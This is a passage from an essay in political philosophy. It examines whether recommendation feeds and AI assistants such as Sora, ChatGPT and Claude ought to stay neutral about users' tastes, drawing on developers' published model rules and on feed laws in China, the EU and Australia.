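The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that such companies govern all the same. In "Governing the Algorithmic City", he describes the growing network of relationships that software mediates, such as those between friends, buyers and sellers, or speakers and their audiences. Whoever runs the software has what he calls intermediary power.

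1. An intermediary decides who can reach whom, what each person sees and what nobody may post.
2. It builds these decisions into the software, so it can often prevent what it dislikes instead of punishing it afterwards.
3. In this way it shapes people's options and, over time, their beliefs and desires.
4. Power of this kind over people needs a justification, which must cover what the power is for, how its holders use it and what right they have to it.

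Sora illustrates the second step unusually well. Users generated every video inside the app, so OpenAI could block a video before it was made. A state that dislikes a film has to ban it, find the copies and prosecute the distributor, who gets a hearing in court.

The fourth step does not by itself require a neutral justification, and Lazar doubts that one is possible. Liberals usually want the state to set fair background rules and let people form their own relationships within them. An intermediary cannot do this, because it designs those relationships. In his lecture "Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention", Lazar adds that theories of free speech generally assume healthy public debate will emerge once the limits on expression are right. They give little help to someone who must decide how to distribute the attention of millions of people. He thinks such a person needs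 a positive ideal, and defends a democratic and egalitarian one.

Lazar is right that standing back is impossible, because a service that fills the next slot has to favour something. But neutrality of justification concerns only the reasons for a choice, and Lazar's own ideal might be neutral in this sense, because a painter and a devoted film fan can both want a public debate in which people count as equals. His argument therefore supports a feed that reduces hostility between citizens much more strongly than one that encourages people to make videos rather than watch them.

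His doubt is stronger when neutral reasons don't settle the choice. Suppose OpenAI had tested two versions of the Sora feed and users were equally happy with both, but one led to more remixing and the other to more watching. Users' wishes could not decide between them. The company could choose at random, but it would more likely go by revenue or by its own view of how people should spend their time. Neither choice would obviously wrong users if OpenAI said which it had made.

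### Leaving, and the editor's freedom

The simplest argument against binding companies to neutrality is that users can leave. Many Sora users did, and they could use YouTube, TikTok or Instagram instead. The argument seems right for an app of Sora's size. If a small company runs a video feed for people who love making things, those who prefer to watch lose nothing.

ChatGPT is much bigger. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* puts its users at more than 1.2 billion a week. Its market power depends on how much users would lose by leaving rather than on size alone, since people who want erotica can find it elsewhere. Suppose a user thinks a rival service would be worth £2 a month more to her, but she values the trouble of moving her saved conversations and teaching the new assistant what she likes at £15. She gains by moving only if she expects to stay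 for more than seven and a half months. Her present service can therefore ignore some of what she wants until the rival's advantage is large enough to make moving worthwhile. If every large rival ranks by the same measure, she gains nothing by switching between them.

Users also have to know about a company's choice before they can leave because of it. An adult whom ChatGPT refuses can see the refusal and look for another chatbot, but a user won't cancel her account over a weight in a ranking formula that she has never heard of. If the ranking has also changed her taste, she may not want to leave.

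The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) recounts how Altman took up the app to learn from it while OpenAI was building Sora. He went from ten minutes before bed to three hours on a Saturday afternoon, enjoyed it "like a drug", and deleted it. This is one small example in support of the defenders of exit, though Altman, unlike most users, had taken up TikTok to study its pull.

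Another objection is that editors have always chosen what their readers see. A poetry magazine does not owe equal space to football, and nobody asks a Catholic newspaper to be neutral about Catholicism. If the law or public opinion required every outlet to be neutral, people would have fewer worked-out views of life to choose from, which a liberal should regret. Patten's argument from fairness applies to governments, but it does not obviously apply to a magazine.

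Unlike a personal feed, a magazine gives every subscriber the same issue, so critics can discuss the editor's choices in public, as they could with the BBC's programmes. Readers can also tell from the cover what kind of magazine it is. OpenAI gave users some of this information by publishing principles that said its feed favoured creativity, but it did not say by how much or for whom.

A company therefore seems to have more of an editor's freedom the more easily people can see what they are getting and go elsewhere. In a crowded market, a feed openly presented as a place for making videos could promote that ideal as freely as a poetry magazine promotes poetry. A general assistant that people use for work, health questions and leisure is more like the only bookshop in a town. The owner may still decline to stock some books. But if she rearranged the shelves for each customer to improve their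 reading, without telling anyone, people in the town would have a complaint that they would not have if hers were one of twenty bookshops.

This makes neutrality a matter of degree for companies, so it gives them no clear rule. It is also stricter about hidden ranking than about open refusal, although refusals get most of the publicity.

### What the developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, have both published rules for how their models should treat people's aims. In the April 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI described the assistant as a tool and promised to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. It has since revised the document several times. *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the changes up to August 18, 2026, and two of the additions concern taste.

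In September 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec called "No other objectives", which limits the goals a model may pursue for itself. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not want to adjudicate morality for its users, and that it wants responses to serve them, not to raise revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI published the piece on March 25, the day news broke that it had shelved the adult mode.

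The word "non-beneficial" matters because it allows ChatGPT to keep a user talking if the conversation benefits her. Somebody then has to decide what benefits her, a question companies hoped to avoid by measuring engagement. OpenAI gave part of an answer in August 2025, when it said it cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. By that standard, a three-minute conversation that helps someone fix a dripping tap is a success. The standard is less useful for someone who came to be amused, since she has no task to finish.

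Some of OpenAI's changes are easy to defend regardless of one's views about taste. In March 2026, for example, it updated a model to use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Hardly anyone, whatever their idea of a good life, wants a chatbot to withhold the end of its answer.

The other addition, an October 2025 section called "Respect real-world ties", is more controversial than it looks. It requires models to avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance, even with a person who thinks of the assistant as a companion. OpenAI put it at the highest level of authority, so users cannot switch it off. This is probably wise for most lonely people, because it protects them from a product that could profit from their loneliness. But a contented hermit like Mang's, for whom friendship has no value, might tell ChatGPT that it is all the company he wants. The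 model would still have to talk to him in line with a more sociable ideal than his own, though the rule wouldn't stop him from living alone.

Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, that it doesn't want Claude to hold people's attention the way media built for engagement do. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because Claude adds something to their lives. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, which makes higher-order preferences the test. The company regards moralising and paternalism as disrespectful, but sees support for a person's growth as a sign of care.

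A perfectionist might appeal to growth. If a man who reads only thrillers asked for another, a friend who cared about his growth might mention *Middlemarch*. Claude could do the same, and mentioning it once, with a reason, seems harmless. The comparison with a friend is less reassuring if Claude mentions the same novel to everyone who likes thrillers. Given the constitution's respect for people's own choices, Claude should drop the subject if the man says no, and a neutralist could ask for little more.

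Rules like these state what a company intends. A user can check them against the answers she gets, but she cannot see why employees choose one version of a model over another. According to Mint, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that revenue would be the company's most important business measure, ahead of the number of weekly users, and that advertising would help pay for the free version. This is consistent with the rule against optimising responses for revenue, since a company can earn money by serving subscribers well. But if people who talk for longer also see more advertisements, the employees who pick the next version will know something users do not, namely which version earns more.

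## Three legal approaches to feeds: China, the European Union and Australia

China, the European Union and Australia have all passed laws that affect what feeds show people. A company can't repeal these laws when they cost it money, as it can with its own rules. A legislator might support such a law to improve people's tastes, to protect their choices or to prevent harm. Each reason supports a somewhat different rule, but it is often unclear from the text of a law which reason is behind it.

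### China: approved values and an off switch

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on March 1, 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translate Article 6 as requiring companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Article 11 specifies where companies must present material that fits these values, including on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. The provisions do not list the values, but Article 1 says that one aim of the provisions is to promote socialist core values.

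Other articles protect users from the companies. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Under Article 17, a company must let users refuse recommendations based on their personal characteristics, or give them a convenient way to switch recommendations off. It must also let them choose or delete the tags it uses to describe them.

The same law therefore contains both perfectionist duties and duties that protect choice, but the second kind does not protect users from the first. A user who switches off personalisation stops the company from using her history, but Article 11 still applies to the front page she sees. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate topic lists or search rankings to influence public opinion, while Article 11 requires them to put approved material in some of the same places.

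The penalties differ too. When a company breaks the rule on addiction or the off switch, regulators can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and suspend its updates if it refuses to correct the problem or the violation is serious. The fine is trivial for a large company, though a suspension would not be. For breaches of the duties on mainstream values, the provisions refer regulators to other laws.

Article 6 may have a perfectionist justification. It does if officials think the approved values make people's lives better, and the article's phrase about moving algorithms "in the direction of good" suggests that they do. But the provisions also cite national security and the public interest. An official who cared only about social stability could defend Article 6 without ranking ways of life, just as the rulers of Convivia defended their official religion.

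Raz's perfectionism gives the provisions little support. He opposes most coercion and thinks people need a variety of valuable options, whereas Article 13 forbids companies to distribute news from organisations outside a range set by the state. A reader whose front page promotes one outlook and who can't turn to a rival newspaper is much worse off than a listener whose radio station plays too much Beethoven.

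Article 18 requires companies to develop versions of their services suitable for minors and to make material that benefits minors' health easy to find. It also forbids companies to push material that might lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or violate social morals. A later regulation, in force since January 2024, requires services such as video apps and social networks to offer a minors' mode with controls on time, functions and content.

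Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had announced a strict version of this in September 2021. Verified users under 14 could use only its youth mode, for 40 minutes a day and never between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The company said the mode would show them science experiments, museum exhibitions and history. The curfew is easy to defend as a way to protect children's sleep, whatever they watch. Choosing museum exhibitions over dance videos also requires judging what is worth a child's time. Haley hoped his listeners would move up from the waltz to the opera, but he left them free not to.

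### The European Union: an option and a duty

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users an alternative to personalisation without prescribing what they should like. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one profiling-free version of every recommender. Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests.

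A video app could comply by showing everyone a feed of the most popular videos in the country. This would help a user who doesn't want a company to study her, but it might not widen her choice of videos. If she loves chamber music, she would probably find less of it there. The justification for this option is still neutral, because nobody has to claim that popular videos are better.

The Act requires platforms to do more than offer this option. According to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The European Commission has relied on these duties in its case against TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

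In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On November 6, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covered how TikTok's main feed responds to interest in a subject by recommending more of it. The Commission thinks this can harm people's mental health when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

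According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that TikTok's measures to vary the feed did not sufficiently reduce repetition. It also found that pressing "not interested" might have little effect, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express requests to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on those requests, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

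The Commission's findings are not yet a final decision, and TikTok can now reply to them. A TikTok spokesperson, quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users had direct control over what they see. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

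The Commission wants to prevent harm, but its main remedy is to give more weight to what users say they want. That would help protect a girl who keeps pausing on weight-loss videos but also keeps pressing "not interested". If a girl with an eating disorder asked for weight-loss videos, however, the same remedy would give her more of them. TikTok would still need a rule for refusing some requests, and only the concern about harm supports such a rule.

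The remedy would also affect people who are in no danger. Someone who watches carpentry videos for hours without pressing anything would get worse recommendations if TikTok ignored viewing time. An EU official accepted that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). To justify changing everyone's feed, the Commission would need, in addition to evidence about eating disorders, evidence that the risk cannot be reduced more narrowly or that using viewing time serves users badly in general. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found that engagement conflicted with users' stated wishes for political posts, but not for posts as a whole.

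In 2025 the Commission also consulted on a possible broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive design as a consumer protection issue.

### Quotas for European films

The EU is much more willing to steer people when it regulates films and television. Its Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires on-demand services such as Netflix to ensure that European works make up at least 30 per cent of their catalogues. Services must also give those works prominence, for example through a dedicated section that people can reach from the home page. The quota does not apply to music streaming.

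A quota set as a share of a catalogue doesn't guarantee a wider range of titles. Suppose a service has 1,000 European titles and 7,000 others. It could reach a 30 per cent European share by adding 2,000 European titles, or by dropping about 4,670 of the others, which would give everybody less to choose from.

The directive's quota counts works by origin, so a dull European sitcom counts as much as a European masterpiece, and Mill's ranking of pleasures plays no part. Dworkin might defend the quota as a way to preserve a rich cultural structure, and Raz might say that people can become film-makers in a small language only if an audience and an industry for films in that language survive. A politician who just wants to protect jobs in European studios could support the same quota without any view about culture.

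Prominence probably influences taste more than the quota does, since a film that nobody notices will have few viewers. But a labelled section is easy to ignore, and viewers can see why its films are there. Secretly adding weight to European films in each viewer's recommendations would be harder to defend, for the same reasons as the hidden weight on quartets in a broadcaster's app.

### Australia: asking people which feed they want

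Australia's rule on feeds, proposed in September 2026, is now law. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill on November 25, and Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that it will take effect in a year.

In *My feed, My Way*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, and communications minister, Wells, explained a policy on feeds of the same name. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users over 16 could have personalised recommendations or see posts from the friends and creators they follow. Albanese said the policy was "not about giving government control" but about giving people control.

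GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the default matters because a platform may already have a tab for followed accounts but return users to recommendations every time they open the app. Under the new law, a user's choice of feed should still apply the next day. The minister has not yet made the rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work.

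The choice determines whose posts appear, but not their order. Suppose a woman follows a football club that posts ten times a day and a string quartet that posts once a week. If the feed shows every post in chronological order, she will see 70 football posts for every quartet post, even if she cares more about the quartet. Ranking the posts by predicted interest would correct this, but it would bring back much of what she may have wanted to avoid.

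Asking people is also different from giving them an option they have to find. Crossbench politicians had wanted platforms to start everybody on a chronological feed of followed accounts and let them opt in to personalisation. To compare the approaches using invented figures, suppose that 400 of 1,000 users would prefer the followed feed if they thought about it and 600 the personalised one. Suppose also that one user in ten changes a default they dislike, and that if the app asks everyone, three in ten dismiss the question and get the personalised feed.

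| Policy | Users left with the feed they would not choose |
|---|---|
| Personalised feed unless changed | 360 |
| Followed feed unless changed | 540 |
| Ask everyone | 120 |

On these figures, asking people leaves the fewest with the wrong feed, and nobody has to decide which feed is better. But if 800 people preferred the followed feed, making it the default would leave 180 with the wrong feed, while asking would leave 240. So even a government that only wants to respect people's choices needs to know roughly what they would choose.

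Albanese and Wells gave no estimate of how many people would choose the followed feed. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, points out that social media users in the EU already have a legal right to opt out of personalised recommendations. Even an exact count of those who do would be hard to interpret. If 1 per cent of TikTok's EU users opted out, that would be 1.7 million people, but the rest might prefer personalisation, not know about the option, or have tried it and found the alternative dull.

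Experiments can help, but only partly. In the 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite, researchers moved some users to a chronological feed, and those users spent considerably less time on the apps. This is an improvement if they had been staying longer than they wished, but they may have enjoyed the new feed less. The experiment also does not show what happens to people who choose a chronological feed, because the researchers assigned it. A better test of the Australian policy would ask a random sample of users to choose a feed, then ask them three months later whether they were glad of their choice.

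### What the reason changes

The feed choice is one part of the Australian law. According to Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, platforms must also submit risk assessments at least once a year and tell the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks, including through addictive features. Individuals will be able to sue a platform for breaching its duty. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

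Anika Wells, the communications minister, compared the law to compulsory seatbelts, plain packaging for cigarettes and gun reform. The three policies have different justifications. Seatbelt laws mainly protect people from their own choices, and gun laws from other people. Plain packaging is meant to make smoking less attractive, so it works partly by changing what people want.

A limit on addictive feeds could have any of these aims. Suppose a government requires video apps to turn off autoplay at 11 p.m. The table shows how the reason for the rule affects who should be exempt and what evidence would count against it.

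| Reason for the rule | Who should be exempt | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better tastes | Perhaps people watching something worthwhile | Viewers replace clips with something no better |
| Protection of choice | Anyone who turns autoplay back on after thinking about it | Few viewers regret staying up |
| Prevention of harm | People who can stay up safely | Viewers sleep no better |

The second and third reasons would justify exempting a contented night worker who watches pranks until dawn, but the first would not. If she slept well and had chosen the setting deliberately, a government that refused to exempt her would need to claim that her pastime was not worth protecting. Legislators can agree on a rule while disagreeing about its purpose, but they will face that disagreement again when someone asks for an exemption.

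Preventing harm is not always neutral either, because somebody must decide what counts as harm. The Australian law covers material promoting hostile attitudes to women. Goel reports that this covers material that expresses hatred of women, presents them as inferior, or encourages people to attack, abuse or exclude them or deny them their rights. A neutralist can support much of this because citizens' equal standing is a matter of justice. It is less clear how the rule should apply to a preacher who tells girls that God wants them to stay at home. He is promoting a conception of the good, and some would say he is also promoting exclusion.

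The government made one concession to this kind of worry by removing a clause that gave ministers the power to define harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*. Most large platforms still opposed the bill because it gave officials some discretion over what was harmful. Industry groups warned that platforms might remove too much to avoid fines. A platform that risks a fine of 5 per cent of its turnover will often delete a sermon if it is unsure whether the sermon counts as harmful.

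### Why children are different

All three legal systems protect children in ways they do not protect adults, and both neutralists and perfectionists can accept this. Mill excluded children from the liberty he claimed for adults. For Rawls, people have an interest in being able to form and revise a conception of the good, and children are still developing that ability. Raz counts mental capacities among the conditions of autonomy, so he too has a reason to protect their development. Deferring to a child's present taste is also a weak way to respect her, since she has had little chance to discover what else she might like.

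The two views differ on how to use this authority. A neutralist would protect children's ability to choose later and introduce them to many ways of life. A perfectionist could also try to give them good tastes while they are young. Douyin's museum exhibitions would suit either purpose, but a youth mode that left out religion because officials thought religion worthless would suit only the perfectionist's. The neutralist must also select what to show, because a child cannot try everything, and parents will disagree about the selection.

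Emily Weinstein told the Harvard Gazette about a 16-year-old who said her feed was full of posts encouraging people to marry at 18 and have children by 20. Marrying young is a respectable way to live, so a neutral regulator cannot treat such posts as harmful just because it hopes girls will go to university. It can object to the repetition, which makes one way of life look like the only one, but it should then object equally to a feed that shows a girl only ambitious young lawyers.

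Regulating a feed's design avoids some of these judgements. The Australian Government now defines the platforms closed to under-16s partly by features such as endless feeds, displays of likes and highly personalised recommendations designed to be addictive. The law firm Lander & Rogers reports that the September draft of the new law also aimed to stop social media platforms from using design features with negative behavioural effects on under-16s. A legislator can support such rules without deciding whether dance videos are worse than history lessons. Weinstein adds that young people should not be solely responsible for resisting designs that exploit their developmental sensitivities.

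The exact age limits are harder to justify. Douyin's limit was 14, Australia's for social media is 16, and the EU plans to exclude children under 13 and allow only limited, supervised access until 15. People become autonomous gradually, but a law needs a fixed age that companies can apply. Enforcement is also uncertain. The Straits Times cites data from Qustodio, a company that makes parental-control software, showing that Australian under-16s were increasing their use of apps such as Instagram and TikTok despite the ban. The data are probably better evidence of how well the ban works than of whether it is justified.

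A child who has spent years in a carefully selected feed may also be badly prepared for an ordinary one. Mill argued that people learn judgement by choosing, which favours giving teenagers more control as they get older. A 15-year-old could, for example, choose her own subjects in a feed that still stopped at bedtime.

### A duty to help people develop

Some scholars think the largest platforms should have to do more than prevent harm and offer an opt-out. Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, argue that people have a claim on how these platforms optimise their recommendations.

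1. The largest platforms perform a public function, even if other institutions could perform it in other ways.
2. People therefore have a claim on the platforms as democratic citizens as well as consumers.
3. Recommenders that perform this function should promote two values taken from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, self-determination and self-development.
4. They should do so in an inclusive and public way that treats people as political equals.
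5. Personalisation that mainly serves the platform fails this standard, so the law should recognise a right to something better.

Young defines self-determination as taking part in deciding what one does and under what conditions, and self-development as being able to learn, use one's abilities and express oneself. A music service could support self-determination by following a listener's instructions and explaining its recommendations, and self-development by offering eight weeks of help with string quartets to anyone who wanted it.

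Under the EU's opt-out, a listener who switches off profiling escapes the company's attempts to guess what will hold her attention, but she also loses recommendations that might have helped her. The proposed right to constructive optimisation would let her keep personalisation and demand that it serve her interests.

One objection to such a right is that it gives the state power over people's tastes. If platforms must promote self-development, a court or regulator will eventually have to decide what counts as self-development. A ministry could count learning about opera but not learning about video games. In Article 6, China already asks companies to use algorithms for good, and they must follow the state's understanding of what is good.

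The comparison with China is unfair to Naudts and colleagues in one respect. They appeal to fundamental rights, inclusion and publicity, so a regulator acting on their proposal would have to give public reasons and could not simply impose an official outlook. People could also develop their abilities through games, cookery or opera. The right therefore need not lead to propaganda, but officials may still favour the kinds of development they recognise most easily. Almost any official would see an opera course as educational, but might think that a teenager who has spent a year learning from video clips how to make electronic music is wasting her time.

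Large fines would make this worse, because a company unsure what a court would count as development has an incentive to promote whatever looks respectable, just as the Australian industry groups expect platforms to delete whatever looks risky. The company could end up recreating Haley's pyramid without employing anyone who loved the music.

The two halves of the right could therefore have different legal force. Courts can enforce much of self-determination without judging taste, by checking whether a feed followed an instruction, whether its explanation was true and whether a setting stayed in place. Sunstein's proposed right not to be manipulated would also fit here, although judges would have to decide which influences exploit a weakness. For self-development, a court could require a platform to let listeners ask for help with an unfamiliar kind of music, but should not fine it because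 too few of them chose quartets. The court could also require the platform to help a techno fan as readily as someone who wants to learn to love quartets.
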